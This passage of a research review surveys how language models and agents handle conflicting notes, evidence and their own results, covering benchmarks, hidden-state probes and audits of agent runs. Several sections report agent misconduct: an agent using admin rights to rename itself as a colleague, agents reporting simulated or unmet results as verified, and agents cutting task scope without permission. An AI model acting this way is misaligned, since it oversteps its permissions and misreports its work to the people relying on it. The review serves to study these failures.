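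The errors aren't specific to memory. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong information as a document, the smallest model followed it 62% of the time, compared with 31% when they presented it as a memory. They report that letting the models reason before answering did not help, but they tested this only with the old note as the sole evidence, so reasoning could not have revealed the current value. The study doesn't show whether reasoning helps when the models have evidence for both values.

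### Conflicts with no right answer

In all the tests so far, one value is correct. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 conflicts that the notes don't settle. In some, the notes apply in different circumstances, and the request doesn't specify which circumstances hold. In others, the notes record a habit that keeps changing, such as a sleep schedule that the user repeatedly adopts and abandons. In the rest, sources disagree. For example, a written policy might require filing an insurance claim one way while somebody has verbally allowed another, and nothing shows whether that person had the authority to allow it.

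Each model received 8 to 11 notes about the conflict, six more on related matters, and an ordinary request for help. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 4 on five abilities, including noticing the conflict, matching confidence to the evidence, and asking for the missing information. The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model averaged less than 15 out of 20.

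Models had more trouble asking a useful question about a conflict than noticing it. In a subset of 60 cases, the GPT-5.4 judge gave their answers an average of 3.27 out of 4 for noticing the conflict but 1.54 for asking a useful question. The widest gap was in the cases about changing habits. Models recounted the history faithfully, scoring about 3.5 for accuracy, but then recommended a fixed routine as if the latest habit would last, so they scored about 1 or less for confidence.

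*STALE* likewise found that recognising a change doesn't guarantee acting on it. The high scores for noticing, however, contrast with the results on *STALE*'s loaded questions and on the ordinary tasks in which models rarely mentioned a conflict. TANGLE's notes are few and short, and most of them concern the conflict, so a model has little else to discuss. The low scores for asking questions also partly reflect the scoring rules. An answer that explains what to do in either case may serve the user just as well as a question.

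The same study tested whether conflicts survive when memory systems extract notes from long conversations. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If the notes keep the written insurance policy but omit the verbal exception, they contain no contradiction for the model to notice, and it gives confident advice.

Always replacing old notes with new ones would prevent the errors about Peter Sagan's team, which came from keeping both versions. But it would cause errors about the insurance claim by erasing the evidence that the claim is in doubt. Yang and colleagues found that fixed rules, such as always following the latest note, give one answer even when the evidence supports none. Kramer proposes that a store record an apparent conflict as a problem to reason about before it deletes either note, since both may be true under different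 conditions. Kramer has not yet measured how well a model can do this.

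## What measurements inside the model show

If the bakery's agent answers "Tuesday" and leaves out the Friday email, it may never have compared the two lines. It may also have registered the conflict and followed the January note anyway. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers look for the difference in the hidden states. In June 2026, Kurfalı and Östling set out three hypotheses about conflicts that models fail to mention:

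- The model never represents the conflict.
- The model represents it early but loses it later.
- The model represents it, but repetition, position, wording or language overrides it.

Here, a model represents a conflict if its hidden states differ consistently between texts that contain a contradiction and texts that don't. If the model never represents the conflict, its hidden states should differ only because the wording does. If it loses the conflict, the difference should appear in early or middle layers and disappear by the last ones. If something overrides the conflict, the difference should last into the final layers even when the model answers "Tuesday" without mentioning the conflict. Repeating or moving the January note should then change the answer without removing the difference.

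Kurfalı and Östling presented these hypotheses as future work, so for now the evidence has to come from studies with other aims.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers give the model texts that they have already labelled as conflicting or consistent, and record a hidden state *h* for each, often at the last token of the prompt. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the following formula gives a value near 1 for conflicting texts and near 0 for consistent ones:

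p(conflict) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

The model doesn't change. The researchers test the probe on texts it wasn't trained on, and repeat the process for each layer. They usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen conflicting text a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe can tell texts that contain contradictions from texts that don't by using any feature that differs between the two groups. If the contradictory texts are longer, for example, the probe may detect only length. Good studies therefore check how well a classifier does using length or vocabulary alone, and test the probe on kinds of problem that were not in its training data. They also compare the probe's results with what can already be learned from the model's output.

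*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that a probe can fail to read a representation that still affects the model's behaviour. Even when a probe succeeds, researchers need an intervention such as activation patching to test whether the model uses the information. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another run and see whether the answer changes.

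### Six kinds of conflict

The broadest set of probes for conflicts within a context comes from Yang and colleagues, who published the ContextConflict benchmark in September 2026. Its 5,781 items come from ten existing datasets, and about 30% of them include material that GPT-5 generated. Three of the six kinds of conflict have one correct answer, and the other three call for a balanced summary. The accuracies below are the best among seven models:

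| Kind | What the evidence contains | Implicit | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | Lines of reasoning with different conclusions | 25.4% | 44.3% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Misinformation | True and false claims | 37.1% | 61.5% (GPT-5) |
| Temporal | Claims that were true at different times | 93.5% | 68.0% (GPT-5) |
| Perspective | Opposing opinions | 49.5% | summary |
| Granularity | Compatible answers at different levels of detail | 7.4% | summary |
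| Ambiguity | Facts about different things with the same name | 0% | summary |

Granularity and ambiguity items aren't contradictions in the usual sense, because all their statements can be true together.

Yang and colleagues paired each conflicting item with a consistent version that kept the question but only part of the evidence. For misinformation items, they kept the correct claims. For temporal items, they kept the claims that fit a single date. They trained a probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and for most kinds of conflict, the probes' AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers.

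Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became readable earliest, and inferential and misinformation conflicts later. The signal for perspective conflicts peaked in the middle layers and then declined. GPT-OSS-20B showed similar trends. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of conflicts they fail to resolve.

The way they built the pairs weakens this conclusion. The consistent version omits some of the evidence, so it is usually shorter, and a probe could separate the two versions by length. Temporal conflicts are a particular concern because they are readable earliest, even though almost all of them are implicit by the benchmark's definition and should be hard to detect. Yang and colleagues attribute this to explicit markers such as dates, but a probe that detects two dates in one version and one in the other hasn't necessarily detected a contradiction. Replacing the omitted evidence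 with agreeing evidence of equal length would be a fairer test.

The models' low accuracy doesn't prove that they ignored a conflict they had registered, either. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 19.5% of the temporal questions correctly, but detecting that two claims disagree isn't enough to determine which one was true in a given year. Some prompts also mentioned possible conflicts. One inferential question came with an instruction to answer "Uncertain" only if the evidence led to conflicting results, which makes it closer to prompted detection than to an ordinary task.

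### The pull of the first passage

Yang and colleagues' results on position are more directly relevant to whether something overrides the conflict. They estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to a summary by leaving out different combinations of pieces and measuring how much less probable the summary became. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, the first piece contributed 69.0% for ambiguity items (an equal share would have been roughly 34%), 38.4% for granularity items (roughly 19%) and 35.0% for perspective items (roughly 22%).

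The hidden states showed a similar bias. When the model read all the pieces together, its hidden state at every layer leaned towards the one it had when reading the first piece alone. Shifting the hidden states to counteract this lean improved accuracy, so the lean probably affects the answers.

The first piece dominated in all seven models. Yang and colleagues overstate this result when they call it an inherent architectural preference, because Qwen2.5-32B strongly favoured the third statement over the first in the baseline layout of Kurfalı and Östling's needle experiments. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the probe study, favoured the first statement in both studies.

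### A signal that seems to disappear

The main evidence that a model fails to register a contradiction comes from Yuan and Vlachos's *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They gave 18 models with up to 9 billion parameters short premises and asked whether a second statement followed from them or contradicted them. Llama-3.2-1B correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, she is married to herself. It identified none of the 4,957 contradictions in one test.

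Twelve of the 18 models identified fewer than 1% of contradictions in the largest test. Five of those twelve also got more than 90% of the valid statements wrong, so the result doesn't show that all twelve have a special difficulty with contradictions. Some of the labels are also doubtful. If Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, the benchmark labels "Alice is next to Charlie" a contradiction, but it would be true if the three were sitting around a small table.

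Yuan and Vlachos trained probes on early layers to predict whether the model's answer would be right, then applied them to late layers. The error rates were:

| | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 33.7% | 58.5% |

In a fourth model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the error rate was already 97.3% in the early layers.

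The late layers must still contain information that separates the two groups, in a form that the early-layer probe classifies incorrectly, although the results for Llama and Gemma make it look as if the model represents the contradiction and then loses that information. This follows because, on a question with two possible answers, reversing the answers of a probe that is wrong 86% of the time makes it right 86% of the time. Yuan and Vlachos describe the pattern as a shift in the representation. They also suggest that unrelated activity may obscure the signal, or that the signal may spread across many directions.

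A more basic problem is that the probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, not whether the statement is a contradiction. Llama-3.2-1B almost always answered that the statement followed, so it was right about valid statements and wrong about contradictions. A probe could therefore predict the model's success from an early sign of its answer. The probe could also use the wording, since "Alice is married to Alice" repeats a name and "next to" appears in different problems from "taller than". An error rate of 0.75% in the first fifth of the layers is more plausible if the probe used clues like these than if it read a logical judgement. When Yuan and Vlachos added a direction derived from the late layers to the hidden states, the model mainly just chose the label "contradiction" more often, even when the statement was valid.

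### Task format

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe with perfect accuracy can be misleading. The researchers took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, which test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, one probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and another identified the source benchmark equally well. When the researchers removed everything that the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

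This fall was almost inevitable because all the deductive problems came from one benchmark, so removing every trace of the source also removed any trace of deduction that a linear probe could use. The experiment shows that the original 100% was no evidence of different kinds of reasoning, but it can't establish that the model reasons in the same way about all three types. Many studies of hidden states have relied on comparisons like the one that produced the 100%.

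ContextConflict avoids the worst of this problem because both versions of an item have the same source and question, but it is still open to the objection about length. Sahoo and colleagues recommend removing such differences before interpreting a probe, and the ContextConflict results would be much more convincing if they still held after that step.

### Whether hidden states know more than the output

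A second objection is that probes may find little that researchers couldn't learn from the output. Besides the words of the answer, the output includes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. If the logits for "yes" and "no" already separate conflicting texts from consistent ones, a probe that does the same hasn't uncovered hidden knowledge.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used that average to choose answers to new questions. On factual benchmarks, this beat, by up to 32 percentage points, choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The comparison used only one way of reading the output, the probability of the answer text.

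Two studies from late 2026 that used stronger baselines found only small gains from using hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* found that adding hidden states to output-based error detection raised the AUC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three points over predictions based on features of the prompt.

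These studies predict whether an answer is correct, which may be harder for a model to represent than a contradiction in its context, where it has read both conflicting statements. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* observes that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent at all.

A closer parallel comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, who asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed by one small edit, which in most cases reversed the meaning, so they conflicted with what the premises implied. The smallest model answered "yes" every time:

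| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC from the yes and no logits | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC from a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 0.6B model's logits favored "yes" less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, but "yes" still scored higher than "no" every time. Subtracting a single constant from the margin of "yes" over "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The 8B model had a different problem, since 113 of its written responses contained neither "yes" nor "no".

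Villuri and colleagues tested each probe on a logical structure that was missing from its training. A classifier based on shared words reached an AUC of 0.759, and a probe on the conclusion alone reached 0.817, so part of the signal came from the conclusion's wording. But when an edit kept the same words and only swapped who did what, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model must have compared the conclusion with the premises to some extent. The signal was weak in the first layers and levelled off by layer 16, with no sign of disappearing later.

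The objection therefore counts against the claim that only the hidden states carry information about the conflict. It counts much less against the claim that the model represents the conflict, because a signal in the logits has persisted through every layer. In this case a general tendency to say "yes" overrode the signal, a cause that Kurfalı and Östling don't list.

### Conflicts that become active during reasoning

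A conflict may be present in the context without affecting the model's reasoning. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective conflicts, which are present in the input, from effective conflicts, which the model draws on at some step of its reasoning. They studied three models that read images and text, using about 7,500 written chains of thought. The conflicts were between an image and the text, or between one of these and what the model had learned in training.

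Overall, 78% to 90% of the chains contained an effective conflict, depending on the model. The range was 82% to 90% when an image contradicted the text, the case closest to a conflict within the context. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the benchmark was meant to provoke conflicts. The rest of the chains are hard to interpret because another language model identified effective conflicts from the written reasoning. That model would miss a conflict that changed the hidden states but left no trace in the text.

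Tang and colleagues then trained a probe to recognise conflicts token by token. The signal was strongest in the middle to late layers, as in ContextConflict. The probe missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflict passages and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Conflict tokens are rare, and if they made up 5% of the text, about four in five of the tokens it flagged would be false positives. Combining the signals over a whole chain of thought identified the kind of conflict much more reliably. But every chain in that test came from a conflicting input, so the test only shows that the signals can distinguish kinds of conflict, which is easier than detecting whether there is a conflict at all.

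Uncertainty is a simpler warning sign, but it may miss some contradictions. If two passages disagree, the model might spread its probability over both answers, and a program could flag the low confidence without a probe. However, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, calculated uncertainty from the logits on open question-answering benchmarks and found that misleading information in the context often made models confidently wrong. Correct information raised both accuracy and confidence.

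That study concerns misleading contexts in general, and two evenly matched conflicting statements might leave a model less certain. But small changes can remove that doubt. In the needle experiments, repetition alone could make Llama-3.1-8B almost certain of one invented name, so a confidence score would not show that the text leaves the question open.

### Which hypothesis the results favour

The evidence favours the view that models represent explicit conflicts but that something else overrides this representation. Probes on the later layers can separate conflicting texts from consistent ones, although text length may explain part of this. The hidden states lean towards the first passage, and repetition and position affect which statement prevails. Lee and colleagues also found that models usually report a conflict when asked about it directly, though the question may prompt a comparison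 they wouldn't otherwise make.

Whether a model represents an implicit conflict seems to depend on whether the task calls for the inference. When Villuri and colleagues asked whether a conclusion followed, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters represented much of the answer. In *STALE*, however, attention measurements suggest that models didn't connect a broken leg with cycling until a question mentioned one of them. Models may therefore often never represent the conflict in ordinary tasks, but the evidence for this is average attention in two models. The idea that models represent a conflict and then lose it has the least support, because it relies mainly on a probe that stopped working when Yuan and Vlachos moved it between layers.

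A decisive experiment would need texts in which the contradiction is the only consistent difference. Suppose two notes each give either Tuesday or Friday as the day of the same flour delivery. Two of the four combinations agree and two conflict, and each day appears equally often in each note in both groups. Neither day alone shows whether the notes conflict, so a linear probe can succeed only if the model has combined the two. Adding texts in which the second note is about a milk delivery would test whether the probe detects contradictions or only different days. To test implicit contradictions, the second note could instead say that the flour supplier has closed, with a note that the milk supplier has closed as the control.

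Researchers would then give the model an ordinary task, such as writing the roster, and train a separate probe for every layer, both at the end of the second note and just before the answer. If the model never represents the conflict, none of these probes should detect it. If the model represents the conflict but then loses it, only the probes on earlier layers should detect it. If the probes on the last layers still detect the conflict when the roster ignores it, something has overridden it.

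Activation patching could then test whether the signal affects what the model does, but the results can mislead. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models detect and resolve conflicts at separate stages. If researchers replace the activity of the attention heads that detect a conflict with activity from a consistent text, the model has no conflict left to resolve, so those heads can wrongly appear to choose the answer. Researchers should therefore also insert the conflict signal into a run where the two notes agree. If the agent then asks which day the van comes, the model can act on the signal.

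## Records of agents at work

In the tests above, researchers planted the contradictions or chose them in advance. An agent on a real task also runs into contradictions that nobody planned, sometimes dozens of steps after the mistake that caused them. To study these, researchers read trajectories and look for places where the agent had evidence against something it was treating as true.

### A message to the wrong person

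Wang and colleagues describe a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

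The agent acted as if it had asked Alex. Two of its observations contained evidence that it hadn't, but it never flagged a problem. The lack of a reply was also evidence, and it became harder to explain with every turn. A person would probably have checked the recipient's name after a few minutes.

### Evidence that went unused

That run is not one of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues annotated for their main results. Eighty-eight of those failures came from two systems in which several language models work together to answer a question. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of experts for each question.

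An agent acted on evidence against the error in only 7 of the 68 runs that contained such evidence before the failure. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The agents usually had plenty of time to notice the contradiction. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, and in 32 of the 68 runs the contrary evidence was already present when the error occurred.

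Noticing a problem seldom led agents to correct the false belief behind it. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false belief, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agents soon fell into the same loop in a different form. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for tracing errors through trajectories, would not count this as a repair, because it requires the agent to explicitly retract or correct its wrong claim.

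Newer models can fail in the same way. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on document collections that include misleading evidence. Its most detailed audit covers three GPT-5.4 runs that ended in a false answer. In two of them, the agent's searches had already returned records that refuted the answer. In one of these two, a run about suppliers, the ninth search again returned a record of late deliveries by a firm called Rook Machining, and the agent still answered "Rook Machining". These runs were picked as illustrations, so they show only that the failure occurs.

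### What failed runs cannot show

An agent that catches its mistake in time will often succeed, and a sample of failures excludes successful runs. The 7 runs out of 68 therefore don't show how often agents use contrary evidence. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a collection of 1,243 annotated runs by search agents, has the same limitation because it also contains only failures.

Another weak point is that Claude did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run, and Wang and colleagues have no figures yet on whether people would agree with its annotations. They compared the step where Claude placed the original error with the step that human annotators had labelled as the decisive mistake, and the two were at most one step apart in 59% of the 88 runs. But this comparison only covers where the error began, and the main result depends on whether something later contradicted the error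 and whether an agent noticed. Claude also had hindsight, which can make a clue look more obvious than it was at the time.

In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Some agents therefore never got to use the evidence, and a few of them might have corrected themselves if the run had continued.

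In the same comparison with human labels, there were 11 runs where Claude placed the original error later than the human annotators had. Wang and colleagues checked these runs by hand and found that, in most of them, the earlier step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and the failure was caused by a different mistake that the agents never corrected. So even failed runs can include contradictions that agents caught.

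### Scientific agents and their hypotheses

Studies of research agents partly avoid the selection problem because they include successful runs. The largest, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight areas, including identifying unknown chemicals, working out hidden circuits and running molecular simulations.

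The findings about reasoning come from a sample of 626 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each one as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, then linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns, such as a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts and the agent never revises. In 68% of runs the agent left some evidence unused, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It revised a belief after evidence had refuted it in 26%. The rates varied a good deal between the three models:

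| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The first row includes every run with at least one unused result, whether or not the result contradicts anything, so it isn't a rate of missed contradictions. In one example, Claude retrieved a list of 20 possible structures for a molecule, including the correct one, then guessed at structures without consulting the list. This was wasteful, but the list didn't contradict anything Claude had said. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine work such as setting up simulations, where much of the output needs no response. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to update it.

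The last row is the closest to the subject here. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of one candidate, an isopropyl ester, for comparison. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed only three, and Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". A few messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations are approximate and can contain errors. This was a weak reason, because an error in the simulation might shift the signal but wouldn't change how many hydrogen atoms the proposed molecule has.

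GPT-OSS-120B left hypotheses untested in 72% of its runs, far more than the other two models. An untested hypothesis is less likely to run into contrary evidence, so the model's low rate of 8% doesn't necessarily mean that it handled contradictions better.

Three experts checked the annotations on 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them. But they were reviewing labels that Claude had already proposed, so they were more likely to catch wrong labels than missing ones. Claude's instructions were also to link two steps only if the text explicitly supported the link, so it may have missed contradictions that have to be inferred. If it did, the figures in the last row are too low. The models are also dated. GPT-4o is from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the three, is from September 2025.

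### Claims that an agent's own table refutes

A table of results offers a cleaner test because anyone can compare its numbers with the agent's conclusion. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass, and the agents had to determine and report whether the light's arrival times could be used to distinguish the two particles.

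In 7 of 28 runs, the agent's result held up but its own data contradicted its explanation. In four of these, the contradiction was in a table the agent had produced. In the other three, the agent would have had to calculate another quantity to see it. Those three agents failed to run a useful check, but they didn't overlook a contradiction already in their context.

One of the four was a run by Claude Opus 4.6. It chose the spread of arrival times as the best way to identify muons, and explained that a muon's long track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at a distance of 10 metres, hardly more than the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed a rival measure, the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon, because it supposedly didn't favour the same particle consistently. In the agent's own table,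 muons had the higher share at all three distances:

| | 10 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muons | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.363 |
| Electrons | 0.170 | 0.200 | 0.338 |

The same agent had just caught another contradiction. Its prompt falsely stated, as background, that electrons would have the higher share of early light. The agent calculated the share, found the opposite and rejected the statement. The four other Opus 4.6 agents and both Gemini 2.5 models given this prompt did the same.

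The agents may have caught the false statement because the prompt told them to calculate the quantity that the statement described, whereas nobody asked them to check their own explanations. The result also fits the self-correction blind spot, since the false statement came from the prompt and the faulty explanation came from the agent. The study can show that agents make this mistake but not how often, because each model had at most five runs per condition and a single author classified them all.

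### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

An agent can give a correct answer that agrees with the data without having used the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li tested for this in October 2026 with 18 multiple-choice questions from published studies of gene activity in individual cells. They edited the data files for each question to make three further versions. One kept the evidence intact but shuffled and renamed irrelevant details, one removed the evidence for the correct answer, and one made the data support a different answer. Each agent started afresh with each version, so the test didn't measure whether it would revise an earlier conclusion.

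In one question, the agent had to say which of four genes identified a type of cell that lines blood vessels. The original answer was PECAM1, and Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed and wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". The results for five models were:

| | Correct with original data | Correct with no data | Said that the remaining data did not support an answer | Followed reversed evidence |
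|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% |

Zhang and Li also calculated how often an agent met three conditions: it answered correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The three Claude models together were right 95% of the time with the original data, but met all three conditions only 41% of the time.

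The question format partly explains this. An agent that must choose one of four options can reasonably pick PECAM1 after ruling out the others. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with the evidence removed, and never with the original data. Evidently, the models had often noticed that evidence was missing, but the original format gave them no option to report it.

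Reversed evidence is harder to explain away, because the data then clearly favour another option. The Claude models kept the original answer in 30% of these runs, and in most of those they didn't mention a conflict. In one run where it did mention the conflict, Claude Sonnet 5 found that a gene called RHO was most active in cones, one of the eye's two main types of light-sensing cell, although textbooks place it in the other type, rods. Claude decided that the RHO data looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. A scientist might do the same with one surprising measurement, but a careful scientist would report it.

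What the model learned in training probably competes with the data here. Zhang and Li tested this by replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude models then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the names visible, and Opus 5.5 did so every time. The agents could therefore read the reversed data correctly. Zhang and Li caution that the codes also removed other clues in the names, so prior knowledge may not be the only cause.

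If prior knowledge is the main cause, the test is a better guide to research on famous genes than to the bakery, because the model has never read about the bakery's supplier. But an agent's notes can have a similar effect to prior knowledge if the agent treats them as established fact.

### False notes, and newer agents

In a well-known early case, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play *Pokémon Red* in a public broadcast in 2025. The game is far too long for one context, so the model relied on a memory store. In March of that year, David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who built the project, told the news site Ars Technica that Claude trusted its old notes almost blindly. It once became convinced that the exit from a forest was at coordinates that were wrong, and it spent hours searching the small area around them, even though every failed search was evidence against the note.

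Hershey considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than earlier models at eventually questioning its assumptions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it reported that the model kept much better notes, including a navigation guide for the same game. Better notes should contain fewer mistakes, but neither account includes a measure of how quickly the models abandoned a false note.

For more recent agents, the best evidence is *Into the Unknown*, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to carry out research that scientists had proposed but nobody had published. Each agent wrote 15 papers and submitted its code and logs with them. In 85 of the 135 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. The agents differed enormously:

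| | Papers with contradicted numbers, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 |

A false number in a paper may come from an overlooked contradiction, but an agent may also invent a result to meet a requirement. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the trajectories themselves. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either relying on a narrow check or accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on with a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

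A run by Claude Fable 5 shows how a check can hide a contradiction. The agent planned to test four methods at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check whether every experiment on the launcher's list had finished. This program reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, but four experiments in the original plan had never run. In later reviews, the agent relied on the report and did not go back to the plan.

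GPT-5.6 Sol did better in one respect, because it stated openly that its method had missed its targets and wrote its paper around that outcome. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped trying to improve the method, but a reader of the paper would at least know about the missed targets.

Claude Opus 5 had 14 papers contradicted by its records and Claude Opus 5.5 had 5, which suggests that newer models are getting much better at keeping their claims consistent with their records. GPT-6 Astra had none, but it also graded the papers, and a model that overlooks a contradiction while writing may overlook it again while grading. A different judge should check GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers before anyone concludes that it made no such errors.

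## Changes to prompts and procedures

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what it reads and what it has to do before it answers. The developer can ask the model to check its work, make the check part of the procedure, or remove the old answer so that the model can't copy it. At the bakery, the agent may ignore an added instruction to "check your notes for mistakes". If a program instead shows a model the January note beside the June email and requires a verdict on whether they conflict, the model has to compare them, though it can still judge wrongly.

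### Reasoning and instructions

When Park and colleagues withdrew a piece of evidence and asked their question again, they sometimes had the model write a brief reason before its new answer. The averages for ten open-weight models were:

| | Should stay: answer only | Should stay: with reason | Should change: answer only | Should change: with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
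| bAbI | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

Reasoning probably made the models recalculate more often. Accuracy rose on cases where the answer should stay the same and fell by at most 1.3 points on cases where it should change. If the models had simply kept more of their answers, accuracy on the "should change" cases would have fallen further. The reasoning adds a few words to the output. The models still got a quarter of the easiest "should stay" cases wrong, because a written reason can contain the same mistake as an answer without one.

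Instructions helped much less. Park and colleagues tested five of the models with a sentence inserted between the withdrawal and the repeated question. Telling the model to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the "should stay" cases by 3.2 points on average, while a general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4. On candidate selection the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the benefit there didn't depend on telling the model what to review. Asking the model to verify its previous answer raised accuracy by 0.8 points when the answer should stay and lowered it by 1.7 when the answer should change.

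Letting the model decide when to revisit the evidence is also risky. On three of the four tasks, models reported less need to revisit it when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. On two of those three, FOLIO and ProofWriter, they were wrong more often when the answer should stay the same.

These small gains seem to conflict with the results on flawed mathematics problems, where an instruction to check raised o4-mini's reporting rate from 4% to 74%. But that instruction made it acceptable to object to the problem, which the model could often do already. In candidate selection, the model has to name a candidate either way, and the instruction helps only if the model compares the scores again. An instruction is therefore an easy fix when a model fails to raise objections it can already make, but it does little to correct faulty revision.

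### Interrupting the model

A model that has just written a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3", usually ends its turn there. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, so the model had to continue from it. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, this cut the self-correction blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to roughly 7%, and raised average accuracy to about 2.5 times its earlier level. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui chose "Wait" because several reasoning models most often began with words of this kind after an error in their own turn.

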